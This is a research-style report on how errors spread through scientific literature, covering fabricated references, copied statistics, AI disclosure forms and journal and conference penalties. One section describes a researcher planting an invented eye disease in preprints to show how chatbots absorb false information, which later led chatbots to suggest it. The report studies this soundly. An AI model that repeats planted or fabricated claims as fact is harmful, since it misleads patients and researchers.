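*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) traces the citations behind two common statements, that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops and that it takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Among 3,693 documents, only about 1.5% of those cited for either figure provide data. Between 60% and 80% of the citation paths end in a document that has no supporting data or doesn't contain the figure. At least six documents cite a 2014 United Nations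 report for the 40% figure, although the report doesn't contain it.

The two figures could still be roughly right. When Puy and colleagues recalculated them from the available data, they got ranges of 18–50% and 45–90%. About 9% of citation paths turned a hedged statement into a firm one, and about 8% did the reverse. The main damage was that readers could no longer tell how uncertain the numbers were. One computer model of the land surface uses the 70% figure to calculate soil moisture, so the uncertainty affects its results too.

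Language models can contribute to this process whenever one text repeats a claim from another. For example, a model that summarises a review for an author may broaden a claim that the review has already broadened.

### Database entries for works that don't exist

Databases can make a fabricated reference look real. An author who searches for the title in Google Scholar may find an entry based only on other papers' reference lists and take it as confirmation that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues measured the rate of references that match no real publication but already appear as references in Google Scholar. That rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four of their collections.

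Two papers could cite the same invented title because one copied it from the other or because a model invented it twice. Copying seems more likely. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, a laboratory test separate from the Lancet audit, found that models given the text around a published fabricated reference almost never invented the same one. However, some of the rise may be double counting, because a preprint and its journal version usually have nearly the same reference list and Google Scholar could treat them as two citing papers.

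Google Scholar entries that come only from citations also make fabricated references harder to count. Both Zhao and colleagues and Topaz and colleagues used Google Scholar to confirm titles, so a fabricated reference could be left out of both counts once enough people have copied it. A checker can avoid this by ignoring these entries, but it will then flag more real books and reports with no other record.

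### Review articles and clinical guidelines

An error in a review article can spread especially far because many authors cite reviews instead of the original studies. In an interview with the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, Topaz said the rate in his audit was 16.7 per 10,000 for reviews and 10.6 per 10,000 for other papers.

The interview describes these figures as fabricated references per 10,000 papers, but they are almost certainly affected papers per 10,000. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2.47 million papers, or 16.4 per 10,000. If the figures were for references, about 95% of the papers would have to be reviews, because this overall rate is so close to the rate for reviews. The audit found 2,810 affected papers, or 11.4 per 10,000, which fits if about one paper in eight is a review.

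Topaz suggests that reviews contain false references more often because their reference lists are longer and because authors often use AI to summarise a large literature. Length alone could explain the whole difference. With 57% more references than other papers, reviews would be affected about 57% more often even if each reference were equally likely to be false. Readers would still be more likely to encounter a false reference in a review than in another paper.

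Clinical guidelines draw on systematic reviews, and Topaz told 林 that some of these reviews already include articles from paper mills. His team didn't follow patients and makes no claim about harm to them. A fabricated reference is unlikely to change a meta-analysis, because a nonexistent study has no data to pool unless someone invents those too. It could more easily support an unchecked background statement in a guideline.

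Selective citation may be a greater risk to medical practice, and it doesn't require a language model or a fabricated reference. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* mapped the citations in 51 follow-up studies of surgery to remove tumours that have spread from the bowel to the lung. It found that researchers who believed in the operation mostly cited one another. Only two of the citations went to an article that questioned whether the operation works.

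### Few corrections

When Topaz and colleagues ran their audit, 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers had no correction or retraction, which means journals had acted on about 45. Topaz told the Indian news site ThePrint that "actual action remains very rare".

The figure doesn't show that journals refuse to correct such papers, because the editors may not have known about the problem until the audit. Many of the papers were quite new, since fabricated references became common only from mid-2024. About one in eleven flagged references was also a false alarm. The share of papers that journals correct within a year of learning about a fabricated reference would be a better measure of their willingness to correct papers.

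Early corrections prevent the most copying. If m is 0.9, removing a wrong entry before anyone has copied it prevents nine copies on average. Once copies are in print, correcting the original does not remove them, and other authors can keep copying them. Topaz considers cleaning up existing papers the hardest task because it is expensive and no institution is responsible for it. According to Practical Neurology, his team recommends screening old papers and adding information about their integrity to article records. This could flag bad references before authors or software reuse them.

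### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscope" appears in scientific papers but doesn't describe a real instrument. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two separate errors. In scans of papers from the 1950s, software joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron microscopy" in the next. The phrase then appeared in papers from Iran in 2017 and 2019, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscope", because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

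A Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper in November 2022 and reported it on PubPeer, a site where researchers comment on papers. Retraction Watch (2025) describes how publishers responded. Springer Nature retracted that paper in 2024, with problems in peer review and irrelevant references among its reasons. The publisher MDPI corrected the phrase in another paper to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended the phrase as a short way to say "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although its paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Snoswell and colleagues report that Elsevier later issued a correction. They found the phrase in 22 papers by April 2025.

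Snoswell and colleagues also tested whether language models had learned the phrase. They gave the models snippets of the original papers and looked at how each model continued the text. GPT-2 and the older BERT didn't produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The researchers think the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that many developers use for training.

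This is good evidence that a published error can enter a model and persist through several generations. It is much weaker evidence that models then put the phrase into new papers. The snippets came from papers that had contained the phrase, so the test doesn't show that a model would suggest it to someone writing about ordinary scanning microscopes. The 2017 and 2019 papers also predate GPT-3, so at least those early cases have another cause. Some later authors may have made the same translation error independently, since it is easier to repeat without copying than a random misprint in a page number.

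### An invented disease

The case of bixonimania is easier to trace because it began as an experiment. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up the eye condition to show medical students how information gets into language models. She mentioned it in a few blog posts and posted preprints about it. One preprint with an invented lead author, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), appeared on Preprints.org on 6 May 2024.

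The abstract of *Bixonimania* looks fairly normal. It describes a trial with 50 participants, in which one group sat in blue light for twelve hours a day for four weeks and a matched control group had no deliberate exposure. But it gives the wavelengths of the blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red.

The full text was an obvious joke. Osmanovic Thunström said in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the methods section included a statement that the entire paper was made up, and that the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

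Chatbots nevertheless began to suggest the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids, they first proposed conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

Then a peer-reviewed study of dark skin around the eyes, published in the medical journal Cureus, cited bixonimania as an emerging condition. Cureus retracted the study on 30 March 2026. According to the retraction notice (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2026), *Retraction*), it had three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease". The notice doesn't name the disease, but the subject and the description fit bixonimania. The authors disagreed with the retraction. It is not known whether they found the reference through a chatbot, a search engine or another paper. Preprints.org withdrew the bixonimania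 preprint on 10 April, nearly two years after posting it.

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. If so, the error spread from preprint to chatbot to journal and back to chatbots, but she didn't report a comparison of answers before and after the paper appeared. It is also unclear whether the chatbots had learned about the disease in training or found it by searching the web. She noticed the effect "immediately", which suggests searching, since a model usually takes months to train and release. The source affects how long an error lasts, because a chatbot that searches can stop repeating a claim once the page carries a withdrawal notice, while a model that learned the claim in training may repeat it until its developer trains a new one.

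### Whether later models will get worse

The two cases show models repeating particular published errors. Zhao and colleagues predict more broadly that future models will learn today's fabricated references, because developers train models on the open-access papers where those references appear. Topaz told 林 that he fears this kind of vicious circle most, but neither audit tested whether it happens.

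In support, Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, in which models deteriorated when trained on text generated by earlier models. But generated text made up most or all of the training data in that experiment, whereas fabricated references were less than 2% of references in each of Zhao and colleagues' collections in August 2025. A model also trains on most of these references only once or twice, so it is less likely to memorise them than a phrase that appears in many papers and news reports.

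So far, newer models do better in tests. Queen and Zou found that recent models rarely invent references when they write short literature reviews, although fabricated references have been accumulating in the literature since 2024. Those references could still be harming newer models if improvements in training outweigh the damage. Researchers could test this by asking models without web access to complete fabricated references whose publication dates are known. If models trained after those dates reproduced the references much more often than earlier models, they must have learned them from the literature.

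## Disclosure cards and statements

A disclosure card is a structured form in which authors record which AI tools they used, what they used them for, and who checked the output. Many journals and conferences ask only for a short statement in the authors' own words, and until recently most statements mentioned little more than language polishing. Either format could help readers decide where to look for errors, but no published study appears to have tested whether papers with a disclosure contain more errors than papers without one.

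### What the forms ask for

Two teams designed disclosure cards soon after ChatGPT's release. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *AI Usage Cards*, proposed a card for every stage of a research project, and Cho, Cho and Cho (2023), in *PaperCard for Reporting Machine Assistance in Academic Writing*, proposed one for writing. DAISY, which Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, describe, is a web form that turns an author's answers into a statement for the manuscript. The three forms have these fields:

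| Information | AI Usage Cards | PaperCard | DAISY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Model, version and dates of use | Model, provider, version and dates of use | Tool and version |
| Ideas and design | Ideas, methods and experiments | Ideas, answers to research questions, outline | Ideas |
| Literature | Finding, adding and comparing sources | Related-work section only | No field |
| Code, data and analysis | Yes | No field | Yes |
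| Text | New, improved or paraphrased text | Original content, drafting, editing, proofreading, advice | Drafting and language editing |
| Figures and tables | Yes | No field | Yes |
| Amount of help | No field | No field | None, low, medium or high for each activity |
| Input to the tool | No field | Prompts, if the authors wish | Data shared with the tool, and safeguards |
| Checking | Steps taken against errors, and a confirmation | Declaration on accuracy, harmful content and plagiarism | Description of human review |
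| Responsibility | Named author with contact details | Accountability and licence terms | General statement |

AI Usage Cards have the most detailed fields on literature, with one for finding work the authors don't know and another for adding references to statements they have already written. The second field is useful to a reader looking for fabricated citations, because more than half of the responses from the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested on a very similar task contained an invented reference. PaperCard has no field for code or data analysis, so it is little help with wrong numbers.

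The designers filled in cards for their own papers. Cho and colleagues reported that ChatGPT wrote some of the content of several sections from their outlines. They edited this text heavily, checked it for accuracy and plagiarism, and printed the prompts. Wahle and colleagues reported using ChatGPT to suggest names for the card, compare versions of their model of responsible use and write an abstract that they discarded. They answered "Yes" to whether they had verified the AI's output, but a reader can't tell from that answer what they checked or how.

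Ahmetoglu and colleagues tested DAISY with 31 academics. Each chose one of their own papers, wrote a disclosure statement for it without help, and then used the form to generate another. The researchers checked each statement for six items: the tool's name, its version, where in the paper the authors used it, why, to what extent, and who is responsible for the content. The unaided statements contained 1.90 of these items on average, and those generated by DAISY contained 4.42.

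Much of this improvement follows from the form's design. The share of statements with a sentence on responsibility rose from 16% to 81%, but DAISY supplies wording for that sentence. The share that gave the purpose of the AI use, which authors usually remember to include without the form, rose only from 77% to 84%. Everyone also wrote their own statement before using the form, so some of the gain could come from practice.

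One author wrote two disclosure statements that conflict, so at least one must be wrong. Without the form, the author reported using ChatGPT for grammar edits and added that the authors had written all the content. With the form, the same author reported that ChatGPT had also drafted or rewritten text in a few places and had generated or revised several figures or tables. The reported version also changed, from GPT-4o to ChatGPT 5.2. The study measured only how complete the statements were, and nobody compared them with a record of what the authors had done.

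### Towards a shared standard

Journals and conferences still differ in what they ask authors to disclose. In a 2026 post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Weaver, Seghers and colleagues describe an effort to agree on a worldwide standard. The World Conferences on Research Integrity started the effort, with support from the International Science Council and publishing bodies. A first consultation ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and a second from July to October 2026. A third, planned for late 2026 and early 2027, will refine a draft called the "Vancouver Standard".

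*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), the discussion paper for the second round, proposes that authors disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or the article. Authors would decide by asking whether a reviewer or reader in their field needs to know about the AI use to assess the work. The paper proposes 18 categories of task, from generating ideas to editing. It leaves open whether the disclosure belongs in the methods section or in a separate statement, and whether authors who made no substantive use of AI should have to declare that.

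The proposed threshold generally exempts spellchecking, grammar correction, polishing and formatting from disclosure. By mid-2025, publishers already exempted stylistic copy-editing but not text generation, according to *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025). Researchers tend to agree. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) asked 109 computer scientists how necessary disclosure is for each of 21 tasks. The respondents rated five as rarely needing it, including formatting references, finding relevant literature and editing for readability.

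These exemptions make it harder to find fabricated citations through disclosure. The fabricated citations in the retracted PNAS commentary came from a formatting step, and Maxim Topaz's untraceable citation was found in a paper he had polished with AI. The consultation includes a question on whether reference formatting should require disclosure, so the final standard could still require it.

### A sample card

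The card below is for the example at the start of this report, a hypothetical paper about a program that reads X-rays correctly 81% of the time at hospital A and 74% at hospital B. The card combines fields from the three forms and adds one on reading.

| Field | Entry | Errors it could help a reader find |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A chatbot without web search, March to May 2026 | Fabricated citations |
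| Literature | The chatbot suggested 12 of the 40 references, for statements already in the draft | Fabricated citations, miscitations |
| Reading | The chatbot summarised eight articles, of which the authors read only the abstracts | Miscitations, overclaims |
| Code and analysis | The chatbot wrote the script that calculates accuracy | Wrong numbers |
| Tables | The chatbot copied the results for both hospitals into a table | Misattributed numbers |
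| Text | The chatbot drafted the abstract and conclusion | Overclaims, misattributed numbers |
| Language editing | The chatbot polished the whole manuscript, including the references | Fabricated citations, overclaims |
| Checking | One author searched a library database for every title. Nobody compared the table with the result files | Wrong and misattributed numbers |
| Responsibility | The authors take full responsibility for the content | None |

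The field on checking is probably the most useful. If it says that nobody compared the table of results with the result files, a reader with an hour to spare could skip the search for fabricated citations and start with the table. But if the table wrongly gives 81% for hospital B, the card won't reveal the error, because the correct value is only in the result files. Few authors would fill in the card this frankly. Anyone willing to admit that the comparison hadn't been done would more likely do it, which would itself be a benefit.

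### How often authors disclose

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, looked up the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. About 70% had a policy on AI writing tools. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned the tools and two allowed them without disclosure. He and Bu then estimated how common AI-assisted writing was from the wording of the abstracts of 5.2 million papers. It grew equally fast in journals with and without a policy.

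Equal growth in AI use is weak evidence that the policies failed, despite the paper's title. Nearly all the policies allow AI, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce its use. He and Bu also didn't know when each policy began and couldn't compare a journal's papers from before and after. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

They also counted disclosures, which tests the policies more directly. Of 75,172 full papers published since 2023, only 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed AI help with writing. The rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but about 40 papers then showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Two thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with a policy, but a similar share of all the journals in the study had one, so there is no clear sign that policies increased disclosure.

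Disclosure is far more common at computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure statements in 64% of 19,525 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR for 2026, and in 40% of 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025. About 96% of the ICLR statements mentioned editing and 16% mentioned code. Synthetic data, the use that the surveyed researchers thought most needed disclosure, appeared in 2%.

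Two other sources report rates between these extremes. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosure statements in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) found them in 14 of 80 articles, all from journals with disclosure policies.

| Source | Papers | Share with a statement | Where authors could disclose |
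|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Leading journals, from 2023 | 0.1% | Often in the methods or acknowledgements |
| *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* | Engineering articles, 2025 | 3.7% | Varied by publisher |
| *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* | 80 articles, 2024–26 | 17.5% | Varied by journal |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | EMNLP 2025 | 40% | Main text or submission checklist |
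| Mohapatra and Pruthi | ICLR 2026 | 64% | Separate section of the paper |

Much of the range seems to come from how a publisher or conference asks for the information. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section, which is hard to forget once it is a normal part of the paper. Statements in the engineering articles were concentrated at Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration. Authors can more easily leave out a sentence about AI if they have to work it into their methods or acknowledgements.

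Timing and field also contribute. He and Bu's sample starts in early 2023, when the disclosure rate was only 0.01%, and it covers all disciplines, while computer scientists adopted AI tools early. He and Bu looked mainly in the methods and acknowledgements, so they may have missed some declarations elsewhere. They also counted only statements about help with writing, but this makes little difference because nearly all the ICLR statements mention editing and would still count.

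For 2027, ICLR made the section mandatory and listed tasks to report, such as implementing methods and interpreting results. For *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read the statements in 160 randomly chosen submissions. None of the authors said they had used no AI. In 61 papers, they reported help only with writing and similar tasks such as literature search. In 98, they reported help with code or the research itself, including 24 in which an AI had done research work largely on its own. Authors may have used AI more than they had a year earlier, but the list of tasks probably also led some to report uses they would otherwise have left out.

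A high disclosure rate doesn't guarantee informative statements. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common. According to the statement, a language model had polished the writing and played no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. That could be true of all 95 papers, but the authors evidently didn't write the statement to describe their own work. A detector flagged the statement as AI-generated, so a chatbot may have supplied it.

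Journals have no reliable way to spot a missing statement. The detector in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) flagged 11.2% of publications by March 2025, though few carried a disclosure. But it flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors disclosed using a language model. Some of those authors may have used the model too lightly for the detector to detect it. An editor who relied on the detector would miss many undisclosed uses and would wrongly accuse some authors, since it flagged up to 2.2% of papers in months before such tools became popular.

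### Whether a disclosure points to errors

The closest evidence comes from *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026), which checked every reference in the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing. It found 38 references whose titles did not exist at the cited location, spread across 13 of the 353 papers from 2025. Some of these titles were rewordings of real ones. It found no such references in the 2021 papers. All four conferences required authors to acknowledge AI use, but no paper acknowledged using AI to generate citations. One paper acknowledged using AI only for grammar, but the link for one of its real references contained a tag that ChatGPT adds.

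Readers therefore can't rely on authors to disclose the use that matters most. The finding doesn't show whether papers that disclose AI use have more or fewer errors than those that don't, because Bienz and colleagues don't report how many of the 13 papers acknowledged some other use of AI. They also couldn't prove that AI had produced the references. Zhao and colleagues found more fabricated references in papers whose wording suggested AI use, but they measured apparent use rather than disclosure, and most authors who use AI don't disclose it.

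ICLR 2026 would be a good place to run the missing test, since its submissions and their statements are public. Bienz and colleagues cite investigations that found AI hallucinations in 60 of 300 sampled submissions. Someone could split those 300 papers by whether they have a statement and compare the hallucination rates. If 64% have one, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 or 14 percentage points. With 2,000 papers, it could detect a difference of about five points.

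A hypothetical case shows how little a disclosure might reveal. Suppose that 10% of papers contain errors of some kind, and that authors disclose AI use in 80% of those papers and 60% of the rest. Out of 1,000 papers:

| | With errors | Without errors | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 80 | 540 | 13% |
| No disclosure | 20 | 360 | 5% |

In general, the chance that a paper with a disclosure contains errors is

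e·d₁ / (e·d₁ + (1 − e)·d₀)

where e is the share of papers with errors, d₁ is the disclosure rate among them and d₀ is the disclosure rate among the others. Here that is 0.08/0.62, or 12.9%, compared with 10% for a paper chosen at random. An editor with time to check 100 papers would examine about 13 with errors by choosing papers with a disclosure, and about 10 by choosing at random. An editor who trusted the papers without a disclosure would miss 20 of the 100 papers with errors.

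The result depends on the ratio of d₁ to d₀, and nobody has measured either. If careful authors are more likely to disclose, d₁ could be lower than d₀, and a disclosure would be a mildly good sign. If every paper must include a statement, as at ICLR 2027, both rates are 100% and having a statement doesn't distinguish papers with errors from those without. If only 0.43% of papers carry one, as in He and Bu's latest figures, looking for disclosures could find at most about 4% of the papers with errors.

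Specific answers could be much more informative. Suppose that 10% of papers contain a fabricated citation, and that authors report taking references from a chatbot in 40% of those papers but only 5% of the others. A paper whose authors report this would then have a 47% chance of containing a fabricated citation. These rates are also invented, but they illustrate why a card with a field for literature could be more useful to a reader than a general statement that the authors used AI. DAISY has no such field, and three of its 31 test users added their literature work by hand.

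### What disclosure may cost an author

Specific answers are useful only if authors give them honestly, and honest answers may lower a paper's ratings. Leysen and colleagues took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027, changed only the AI-use statement, and had six AI reviewers, five of them language models, rate the versions. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research did not get significantly different ratings from statements of no AI use. Every reviewer gave lower ratings on average to papers with a statement that AI had done all the work. Three of the six also gave significantly lower ratings when the statement was that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the text, even with the authors reviewing each step.

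Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where a single AI reviewer decides which papers to accept, and one accepted paper switches to the statement about an agent. Where the drop in ratings was significant, the switch raised the paper's chance of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points more than a second review alone would. Real conferences use several reviewers, and the researchers tested only one main wording for each level of AI use. Their statement about the agent was also blunter than most real ones, in which authors typically write that AI "assisted" them. Authors may be vague on purpose if they expect a penalty for being clear.

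People may react in the same way. He and Bu suggest that some authors don't disclose their AI use because they fear stricter scrutiny or damage to their reputation. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that isolates the effect of an AI-use statement on human reviewers, but they cite an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which machine-learning experts rated abstracts more highly when told how much of the text a language model had written than when they had to guess.

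### The defence and the charge of "paper compliance"

The main argument for disclosure is accountability, and most supporters don't justify it as a way to find errors. Wahle and colleagues want each card to name someone whom readers can contact about a problem, since nobody can hold a model responsible for a false statement. Disclosure also matters for reproducibility when a model is part of the method. If a model labelled the data for a study, other researchers need to know which version it was, because a newer one might label the same data differently.

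Another argument for disclosure is that it builds trust. Readers who know what a model did don't have to guess, which may be why Akpinar and colleagues' experts gave higher ratings when they knew. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that a statement made in advance can protect authors if a detector wrongly flags their work. Filling in a form can also make people think about what counts as AI help. One DAISY user had assumed that no disclosure was necessary, but realised while answering the questions that translation tools and advanced grammar checkers counted.

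*AI Disclosure Without Accountability* argues that disclosure rules produce "paper compliance", in which authors satisfy a requirement with a minimal statement that nobody can verify. Of the 14 disclosures it found, eight were vague acknowledgements, five described the AI use in more detail, and one included some documentation that would help a reader trace it. The paper treats the 66 articles without disclosures as evidence of weak enforcement, which goes too far because some of their authors may not have used AI in a way that required disclosure.

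The 95 identical statements at ICLR are stronger evidence for the criticism, as is the gap between what researchers expect from statements and what the statements contain. Of the researchers Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed, 71% expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work in the statement, but only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones did so. Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend a template that includes such a sentence. This would certainly raise those percentages, though authors can paste a sentence about responsibility as easily as any other.

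Weaver and colleagues also want to avoid a box-ticking exercise, and their discussion paper includes samples of what better disclosure might look like. In a generic statement, the authors say they reviewed and edited all AI-generated content, while in a more descriptive one, a particular author says they checked every study in the reference list against the original publication. An editor could ask that author about a miscitation, and someone who hadn't done the check would have to lie to sign the statement. Some researchers would consider this much documentation excessive, according to the discussion paper, and the standard may not require it.

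### Declaring use and supplying provenance

Even a detailed disclosure is only the authors' account of how they worked. Provenance, the record of where each statement or number came from, gives readers something they can check for themselves. For the X-ray paper, the two would look like this:

| Error | What a disclosure might contain | What provenance would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | A chatbot suggested some of the references | A working link to each cited article |
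| Miscitation | A chatbot summarised some of the articles | The passage that supports each citing sentence |
| Wrong or misattributed number | A chatbot filled in the table | The result file and calculation behind each number |
| Overclaim | A chatbot drafted the conclusion | A list of the hospitals and patients in the test |

A disclosure can at best suggest where to start looking for errors. With a provenance record, a reader can find an error without knowing whether a person or a model made it, so the authors' honesty about AI matters less. Readers can also use the record to catch human mistakes, including the miscitations that were common long before ChatGPT. Software can use it to check a paper automatically, for example by recomputing each number from the raw data.

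Provenance also has gaps. A reference can link to a real article but list the wrong authors, and someone still has to judge whether the cited passage supports the sentence. Hospitals usually can't publish their patients' X-rays, so the authors might share the program's output for each image and keep the images private. Linking each printed number to its file also doesn't show which runs the authors left out. Readers need the full logs to find those runs, and the consultation on the shared standard includes a question about whether authors should state if they have kept the logs.

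Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, argues that responsible use of a model also requires that, for each claim the model helped to shape, at least one author can understand, justify and defend it. An author who writes "I used model X to suggest citations" may not know why any of the cited articles supports the argument. A complete set of links and files wouldn't prove that the author understands this either, but it would give a reviewer specific passages and calculations to ask about.

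## Rules and penalties at journals, conferences and preprint servers

Journals have long held authors responsible for everything in their papers. Since late 2025, conferences and preprint servers have added automatic reference checks, bans and limits on how many papers one person can submit. The checks have stopped some papers with fabricated citations, but there is little evidence so far that any of the rules has made published papers more accurate.

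| Kind of rule | Example | Errors it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Medical editors' refusal to accept AI tools as authors | All four, if authors check their work |
| Screening | ICLR's search for cited works before acceptance | Mainly fabricated citations |
| Penalties | arXiv's one-year ban for unchecked model output | Errors that leave clear proof, mainly fabricated citations |
| Limits on volume | arXiv's limit of two papers a month | None directly |

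### Making authors responsible

The usual rule at journals is that an AI tool can't be an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work. The rule comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors in all fields. Both have held this position since 2023. COPE adds that a tool can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. The ICMJE also expects authors to review what a model writes, since the text can sound authoritative and still be wrong.

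Conferences have similar rules. NeurIPS (2026) lets authors use any tool but makes them responsible for all text, figures and references. Under its handbook, hallucinated citations violate its Code of Conduct. In 2026, FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned text written by language models. In 2027 it will allow such text if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*).

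A rule that holds authors responsible for their papers covers miscitations and overclaims as well as fabricated citations, but someone still has to find these errors. He and Bu compared how much authors used AI at journals with and without AI policies. They didn't measure errors, so their comparison can't show whether the responsibility rule makes authors more careful.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, also asks authors to show that they understand their work. Each submission for 2027 needs a video of 20–30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. The organisers argue that AI tools now let people make progress on important problems without understanding them, and that such authors couldn't answer basic questions after a talk. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides but must give the presentation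 themselves. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The video could expose a proof that the authors can't explain or a claim that they can't defend, but it would do very little to catch an invented reference or a wrong digit in a table. It is also a weaker test than a conversation, because reviewers can't ask questions and an author could rehearse a script that a model wrote. The organisers call the rules experiments, and there are no results yet because they won't announce their decisions until February 2027.

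### Screening before publication

Many publishers match references with database records during production to add links, and some journals ask the author about a reference that has no match. Staff at one journal found the untraceable citation in Maxim Topaz's own paper, for example. But Zhao and colleagues estimated that 85% of the fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal versions, so most journals in their data either didn't run such a check or didn't act on it.

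Conferences have published more detail about their screening. In November 2025, ICLR announced that it would reject papers with hallucinated references, or with extensive AI use that the authors hadn't disclosed. It would use detection tools only to find candidates, and would act only when a senior reviewer found concrete evidence. ICLR's later account describes how this worked for references:

1. A program extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in several databases and on the web.
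2. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, examined the references that the program had flagged.
3. The program chairs, who run the selection process, checked every flagged reference again themselves, so at least three people looked at each affected paper.
4. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed case, and its authors could appeal.

The human checks were necessary because the program raised many false alarms. For instance, it flagged real works whose non-English titles the authors had translated into English. This could have been unfair to researchers who cite a lot of work in other languages.

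ICLR rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions for rule violations of any kind, but it didn't report how many of these had invented references. Bienz and colleagues cite investigations that found AI hallucinations in 60 of 300 sampled submissions. If that rate held for the whole conference, about 3,900 submissions contained hallucinations, and at most a fifth of them were among the 779 rejected. The sample may not be representative, and authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, which could include many of the rest. Counting the fabricated references in the 5,355 accepted papers would show how many the screening missed.

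Reviewers for ACL, the computational linguistics conference, found many invented references during peer review, and the organisers rejected those papers. The organisers then ran an automatic check on the final versions of accepted papers and found over 100 more that cited works that don't exist. People confirmed each case, and ACL withdrew its acceptance of all of them, which kept these references out of the proceedings. An automatic check at submission would have saved reviewers time and might have spared some authors from booking travel, but it would have missed references added later.

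arXiv uses peer review elsewhere as a filter for two types of paper. Since late 2025, its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers (papers that argue for a view) only if they have already passed peer review. The Decoder reports that these were never officially accepted types of content, although moderators had often let them in. Review articles are a sensible target, since the Lancet audit found more fabricated references in them than in other papers. But peer reviewers miss most fabricated references too, so the rule probably reduces arXiv's workload more than its error rate.

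None of these checks would reliably catch a miscitation, a misattributed number or an overclaim.

### Penalties after discovery

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit even one paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, said such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper" (404 Media). It includes hallucinated references and comments that a model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026).

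The threshold prevents bans based on a guess about an author's writing style. It also limits bans to errors that an outsider can prove from the paper itself, which excludes most misattributed numbers. Tay points out that academic search tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers, but authors who use them can still cite a paper for a claim it doesn't support. An author who switched from a chatbot to such a tool would therefore be much less likely to be banned, even if they still published miscitations.

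Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv may be unable to police it, Times Higher Education reported in *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The potential number of violations supports their concern. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers with a few unmatched references had risen by 3.6 percentage points by 2025. If 3.6% of arXiv's 42,152 submissions in October 2026 contained a fabricated reference, about 1,500 papers that month would qualify for the penalty, most of them with several authors.

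There is no before-and-after evidence on the ban yet. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and the Lancet audit ends in February 2026, both before the ban began. Repeating either count for papers from late 2026 would begin to show its effect, although better models could also lower the rate. A comparison with bioRxiv would help separate the two effects, as long as bioRxiv hadn't introduced a similar ban.

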